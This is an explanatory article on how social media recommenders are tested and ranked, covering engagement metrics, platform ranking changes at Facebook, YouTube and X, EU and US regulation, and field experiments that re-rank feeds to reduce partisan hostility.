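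Chance can make a useless early measure look predictive. Suppose a company takes users who all had the same feed and randomly labels half of them "treated". If the treated group happens to include more heavy users, it will have more clicks in the first week and more visits six months later. Across many such tests, clicks will seem to predict visits even though no treatment had any effect. One remedy is to randomly split both the treated and untreated groups in two, then take the early measure from one half of each group and the late measure from the other.

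A measure can also stop working once staff try to raise it. People who are active on day 7 may tend to be active on day 60, but a company that sends everyone a notification every seventh day raises day-7 activity without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

### People outside the treatment group

Even a very long A/B test is reliable only if treating one user doesn't affect another. On a social network, it often does. Suppose a new ranking makes people write 10% more comments, and receiving comments makes people visit more often. If half of all users get the new ranking and friendships are spread evenly across the groups, everybody receives 5% more comments. Both groups visit more, so the test shows no difference in visits. After a full launch, everybody would receive 10% more comments.

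Operators can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or countries to one version, so that most friends are in the same group. But there are far fewer towns than users, and towns differ in many ways, so the results are noisier.

Creators' reactions are harder to measure, because a test reaches too little of their audience to change what they make. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who post or on viewers' friends. Google's team similarly noted that a test on users can't capture how advertisers react.

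### What platforms learned about other signals

Platforms have learned a fair amount about how to keep people coming back. Ranking by predicted engagement clearly does this better than chronological ranking. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent fell by 3% after ten days of a mostly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. Reactions that take more effort, such as long comments, tend to predict retention better than likes do.

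Participants in the earlier workshop also reported that many quality scores correlate negatively with engagement, particularly for posts about politics and health. Giving quality some weight therefore lowers engagement at first but often increases retention later. Posts that attract reactions from a varied audience also tend to be of higher quality, which supports bridging-based ranking.

Surveys about individual posts can reach people who rarely press feedback buttons, because the platform chooses whom to ask. But few people answer surveys, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predictions and real answers. If both follow bell curves, a model this accurate would pick the better of two posts about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance but may still be useful over billions of choices.

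The wording of a survey question also matters, since users answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion, so "we asked our users" is a less neutral defence than it sounds.

Negative feedback can improve recommendations even when it is rare. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company trained a model to predict negative reactions and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

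Ranking changes have little effect on broader outcomes, as in the experiments around the 2020 election. They typically shift well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in ranking, but companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably more interested in those alternatives than most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive" across the industry.

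### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between people. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like counted as one point, a reaction or plain reshare as five and a substantial comment as 30. Giving comments more weight than likes was reasonable, since they take more effort and can signal real contact between friends.

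The company's tests found little benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 holdout test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

Most worryingly, the Journal reported that European political parties had told Facebook they were publishing more negative material because of the change. Staff at one Polish party estimated that attacks had risen from 50% to 80% of its posts. A comparison with a holdout would not detect this shift, because users in the holdout followed the same parties and saw the same new posts. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their attacks, but the estimate fits the argument that ranking changes what creators make.

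Facebook reversed parts of the formula over the next few years. It cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, according to the Washington Post. In a 15-day test that year, it ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time", which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also used different ranking rules for politics and health.

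These reversals took two to three years, although changing a weight takes minutes. Teams had to notice the problem, attribute it to the ranking and persuade executives to accept lower engagement.

### YouTube's move toward satisfaction

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, which promotes videos with misleading titles even if viewers leave after ten seconds. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

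Watch time also counts videos that people failed to stop watching, so YouTube began asking samples of viewers what they thought of particular videos and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One version offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable because people tend to give high ratings, so an ordinary scale doesn't separate good videos from excellent ones.

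A 2019 paper by YouTube engineers describes how the ranking uses these predictions along with engagement, so surveys supplemented watch time. The company also made a change intended to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

YouTube's account is plausible, but most of it comes from the company. Several platforms reported at the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Viewers surveyed right after a video also can't say how a year of such videos has affected them.

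### X's reply predictor

X changed its ranking in July 2026 after staff noticed that angry replies were spreading the posts that provoked them. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, described the change a month later in response to the audit of people's values by Epstein and colleagues. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. He claimed that this had reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

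In an invented example, a stranger's provocative post has a 6% chance of getting a reply and a friend's holiday photo has a 2% chance. If the recommender multiplies each chance by five points, the provocative post scores 0.30 and the photo 0.10. If a boost for friends' posts then multiplies the photo's score by 15, the photo scores 1.50 and ranks above the provocative post.

The provocative post keeps its 0.30 points, so it loses its place in the feed only if enough posts by friends outrank it. Someone with few active friends on X might see little change. A friend's political rant also gets the boost, even if the expected replies are angry.

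X had adjusted the visibility of friends in the same month for a related reason. Bier wrote that the system had lacked data on which users follow each other, and that replies had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

The drop in ragebait is X's own claim, and in his statement Bier didn't define ragebait or say how X had measured it. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and an Engadget reporter wrote that his own feed seemed to contradict the claim. thezvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that accounts the blogger followed made up 37% of the first 300 posts in his feed after the July changes, up from 27%. This fits the claim that X showed people more posts from accounts they know, but it covers one person's feed and doesn't measure anger.

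X has continued to change its rules. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's outside reading of the public code, reports a rule under which posts that fish for replies get no points for those replies, but he could not confirm that it was active. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation. YouTube had a similar problem when it ranked videos by watch time.

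### What staff have a reason to notice

The same announcement came with a chart of rising time spent on X. A company that presents rising time spent as a success will find it hard to launch a change that reduces it, even if the change helps users.

Retention is a better target than time spent, because people can leave a service that annoys them. But it misses harms that don't make people leave. Students who stay on TikTok because their friends are there, and would pay to have everyone quit, count as retained users. So does someone who comes back every day to read lies about a neighbour, who may not use the platform.

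Companies also care about quality because of advertisers, regulators, the press and their own ethics. These reasons can outweigh a small loss of engagement, but staff need evidence of a problem, and the tests measure engagement far more precisely than harm.

Human review may not correct this bias. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, warn of cascade failures, in which several apparently trivial mistakes combine into a serious one. For example, raters might misjudge sarcasm in one dialect, and a quality model might learn their mistake. The recommender might then rank posts in that dialect much lower, so fewer people would see them and fewer would complain.

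Kennedy and colleagues cite research in which human overseers of other automated decisions made the "correct" choice only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. Three reviewers who each missed half of all problems independently would together miss only one in eight. But if they all missed the same half because they shared the same goals, adding reviewers would not help.

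The paper is a short position paper and doesn't measure how often reviewers of recommenders fail. Facebook's experience shows that staff can find a problem and still need years to get it fixed. Giving a team goals that don't depend on engagement and the authority to block a launch might therefore help more than adding another reviewer.

### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes.

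These large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their systems endanger elections, public debate, minors or people's mental health, and then reduce the risks they find. They must also assess these risks before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. A two-week test of clicks is poor evidence for such an assessment. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

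In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Act. It fined X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, but not over ranking. In January 2026, the Commission widened an open investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommender. In February, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a decision.

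The non-profiling option will have little direct effect if few people use it. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve the choice of users in the Netherlands who pick a non-profiled feed, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to a profiled one.

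The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) criticises laws that push chronological feeds or ban personalisation, arguing that they offer a false choice between those feeds and today's defaults. It calls for recommenders that serve users' long-term interests instead. That is a better goal, but it is much harder for a regulator to check than whether a feed is chronological.

### American laws and rulings

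Recent US state laws on feed design have focused on children. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds that select posts using a minor's personal data ("addictive feeds") unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the California law.

Laws that cover adults' feeds face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression protected by the First Amendment. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, and that the federal law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts therefore did not cover those recommendations. TikTok's algorithm had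 shown a video of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying the challenge.

If other courts follow both rulings, injured users will be able to sue more easily over the results of a company's ranking, but governments will have more trouble telling companies how to rank. More rulings like the one against Meta and Google over addictive design would give operators a financial reason to measure harms that don't show up in their retention figures.

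## Field tests of feeds re-ranked for social goals

Platform companies run nearly all tests of new rankings and decide which results to publish. Outside researchers can't edit Facebook's code, but with a participant's consent, they can change the feed after it reaches the participant's browser and test whether a different ranking makes people less hostile.

### How outsiders can re-rank a feed

In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain how to re-rank a feed with a browser extension. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts that X sends and forwards it to the researchers' server. There, a small classifier picks out the political posts and a large language model scores them for qualities such as hostility. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the participant sees X's usual page with working like and reply buttons.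 Researchers can also insert short survey questions between the posts.

Like the sliders for personal values, the extension can only reorder posts that the platform has already selected, so it can demote posts more easily than it can promote a kind of post that is rare in the feed. To add posts, researchers have to collect them elsewhere, such as from other participants' feeds or a list of public accounts.

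The method also can't change a whole network's feeds at once, and the experiments described here did not change feeds in phone apps. The platform keeps learning from what participants do with the altered feed, so the posts it sends next may partly reinforce or counteract the researchers' ranking.

### Ten days with fewer or more hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported the first large result of this method. Its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

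In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About one in ten posts that participants saw before the treatment met this test.

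The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed some of them for the next seven. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment with its own control group, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The study was completed by 1,256 people. The table shows effects on scales from 0 to 100.

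| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these effects are statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the cut in exposure and from −4.8 to −0.2 degrees for the increase. The two effects look similar in size, although the cut was 91% and the increase only 23%. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, the increase would have about a quarter of the effect of the cut, or roughly 0.5 degrees. The intervals are too wide to rule this out, so we can't conclude that adding a hostile post does more than removing one.

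The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey taken the day after the treatment ended. Because that survey came so soon, it can't show how long the extra warmth lasted. 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts in the preprint. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Drops of this size would worry an operator, but the experiment was too small to distinguish them from chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time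 on X and gave fewer likes.

The treatment was also unusually concentrated. The researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political and asked the rest to use X every day, only through its website. Participants had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day during a presidential campaign.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested more rankings for longer. They held a competition for designs that might improve relations between people, and expert judges picked three entries. The team added two rankings of its own, based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

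*Uprank Bridging* orders posts and comments by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* uses the same average B but subtracts a score P for manipulative rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and a score T for toxicity, such as insults:

score = B − ½P − ½T

For example, a well-argued but furious post about a school closure might have a B of 0.5, a P of 0.4 and a T of 0.2. A friendly question about bread might have a B of 0.3 and zero for the rest. The first rule ranks the furious post first, with 0.5 against 0.3. The second rule lowers the furious post's score to 0.2, so the question ranks first.

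The three winners changed which posts people saw:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to value. It is the closest of the five to max-min agreement, but it relied on the model's guesses and not on real people's ratings.
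- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning, matched to topics the user had seen before. These made up at most 15% of the feed.

The extension ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The main sample was the 9,386 people who completed a first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Each ranking had around 1,400 users, and the control group had about 2,700. Everyone saw the normal ranking for at least the first two weeks, which gave the researchers a baseline. They estimated each ranking's effect by comparing how much its users and the control group had changed since the first survey.

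The polarization index combines how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other one with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. The experience index covers whether people had recently found something useful, harmful or meaningful on the platforms. Both are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
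|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

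If attitudes follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.027 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. The rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of widening. But the average gap was about 40 degrees, so the rankings closed less than 4% of it.

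The rankings had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News* did not make people better informed. Across all five rankings, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly, but not significantly, among Democrats. The researchers compared many subgroups, but the difference between these two groups is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Trust in other people in general, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

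### How firm is the effect on polarization?

Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarization, reported experience and time spent. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result but only about a 1% chance of three. So the rankings probably had some effect. The evidence for an effect on polarization alone is weaker. The p-value for polarization is about 0.02, and the strictest common correction for testing ten outcomes requires a p-value below 0.005. The drop in reported experience would meet that threshold.

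The 1.5-degree figure is weaker still, because it is significant only at the 10% level. The combined index is significant at the 5% level, but the researchers had not specified in advance exactly how they would combine its parts. This omission matters more for an effect so close to the threshold than it would for a large one.

About half of the drop in polarization came from people feeling cooler toward their own party and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other side, and neither change was statistically significant by itself. If the 1.5 degrees split the same way as the index, people felt only about 0.7 degrees warmer toward the other side. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 measures only warmth toward the other side.

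All five rankings may work equally well, even though only two had statistically significant effects. If each had a true effect of −0.027, we would expect one or two to reach significance by chance, given the margin of error in each group. The data are too imprecise to show whether *Add News* is better than *Diverse Approval*.

Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. People in the treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But the participants were unusual to begin with. Fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people who started the screening questionnaire ended up in the sample, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the treatment, the estimate fell to −0.015 and was no longer significant. Most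 of the effect may have come from X, but the estimate from the smaller sample is too imprecise to show that the effect was different among the remaining participants.

Jigsaw helped fund the two rankings that used its classifiers, and Jigsaw staff are among the paper's authors. The paper declares no competing interests. One of those rankings significantly reduced polarization, but so did *Add News*, which did not use the classifiers. The team registered its outcomes before the treatments began, which limited its freedom to choose which results to emphasize afterwards.

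### Did engagement survive?

The paper's subtitle promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". On X, most of the rankings increased the time people spent, which suggests that X's own ranking doesn't maximise it. On Facebook, the time participants spent on their computers fell by 0.37 minutes a day from about 5.6 minutes. This 6.5% drop is about twice the early loss in Facebook's 2018 test of a mostly chronological feed.

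The pooled minutes for all five rankings match, to within 0.001, those in a supplementary table for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. So do the counts of likes, shares and other reactions. Two different samples would be very unlikely to match so closely on eight numbers, so one set is probably a mistake. A simple average of the five rankings gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. These have the same signs as the pooled figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

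The extension counted only minutes on a computer. Someone who disliked the new feed might have opened the phone app instead, where the platform's ranking was unchanged. That would look like a drop in Facebook use even if total use stayed the same. Similarly, some of the extra time on X may have been time that people would otherwise have spent on it on their phones.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarization without a significant drop in reported experience. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* made people's experience worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that people dislike bad news and being contradicted, and that they may have missed posts from accounts they follow. Missing those posts can't be the full explanation, because *Diverse Approval* also inserted posts from strangers and hardly affected people's experience.

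### Small and lasting, or large and brief

Other treatments have produced larger changes. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, *Why depolarization is hard*, in which attempts to reduce partisan hostility shifted ratings on the 100-degree scale by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these attempts were one-off, such as a single conversation or video. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood question whether the effects last and whether anyone could deliver such treatments to millions of people.

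A ranking, by contrast, can run every day. Whether it has a larger average effect than a one-off treatment depends on how quickly the one-off effect fades and whether the ranking's effect holds steady. Suppose a one-off treatment moves someone by 5.4 degrees and its effect halves every week. Its average effect over a year is 0.15 degrees, a tenth of what a ranking would achieve if it held people at 1.5 degrees throughout. If the half-life were six months, the one-off treatment would average 2.9 degrees, more than the ranking.

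The closest comparison is a field experiment by Levy (2021), in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets with opposing political views. Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarization by 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations, close to the 0.044 for *Add News*. They suggest that the similar results from Levy, Piccardi and their own experiment may mean that the findings replicate. The results agree in direction, but the confidence intervals are so wide that many small effect sizes would be consistent with all three. The two extension experiments also shared two researchers, Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein.

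More exposure to opposing political views does not always reduce polarization. A 2018 experiment by Bail and others, cited by Piccardi and colleagues, found that it increased polarization. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, warn that findings about Facebook might not hold for TikTok, and that findings about Twitter from four years ago may no longer apply to X.

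### Would the effect last and grow on a whole platform?

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's website, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The paper is more cautious, saying that the experiment probably captured equilibrium effects because users adjust to a new ranking within about three months.

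The timing of the surveys makes even the cautious version uncertain. The two Jigsaw rankings started on 6 September, but the other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. The second survey began on 29 October, when those three had been running on Facebook for only eight days. About 60% of the follow-up answers came from that survey, and the main estimate averages them with the answers from January. A compounding effect should be larger in January than in November, but a single average can't show whether it was. The three-month figure also comes from research on how people's use of a service changes, and hostility toward a political party may change at a different speed. The researchers also didn't measure attitudes after people returned to their normal feeds.

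Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would reach phones, where most people use social media. People who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends. And creators, including politicians and journalists, would have a reason to write more constructively.

The first reason is the strongest. If a participant did 40% of their scrolling on a computer and the effect were proportional to exposure, treating all their scrolling would increase the effect from 1.5 degrees to 3.75. But each additional hour of treatment might change hostility less, and someone who glances at five posts on a phone while waiting in line may absorb less than someone at a desk.

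Creators could strengthen or weaken the effect by how they respond. Those who lose reach because their posts are insulting could stop insulting people, or they could learn to express the same contempt in language that the classifier scores as compassionate. The researchers dropped Jigsaw's nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length. On a platform that ranked by it, writers would have learned to pad their comments. The people whose posts appeared in participants' feeds didn't know that anyone was ranking their posts for compassion or nuance, so they had no reason to game the classifiers.

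Users might also react differently if they knew how their feeds were ranked. Participants had agreed to changes in their feeds but didn't know which ranking they had. If a platform announced that it was reducing partisan hostility, people would be suspicious about whose posts it was moving down, and some might switch to the chronological feed or leave. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the ten-day experiment, told Northeastern University's news site that her team had reordered posts instead of removing any because of possible concerns about censorship. Three of the five later rankings added or replaced posts, so they would probably attract more of that criticism.
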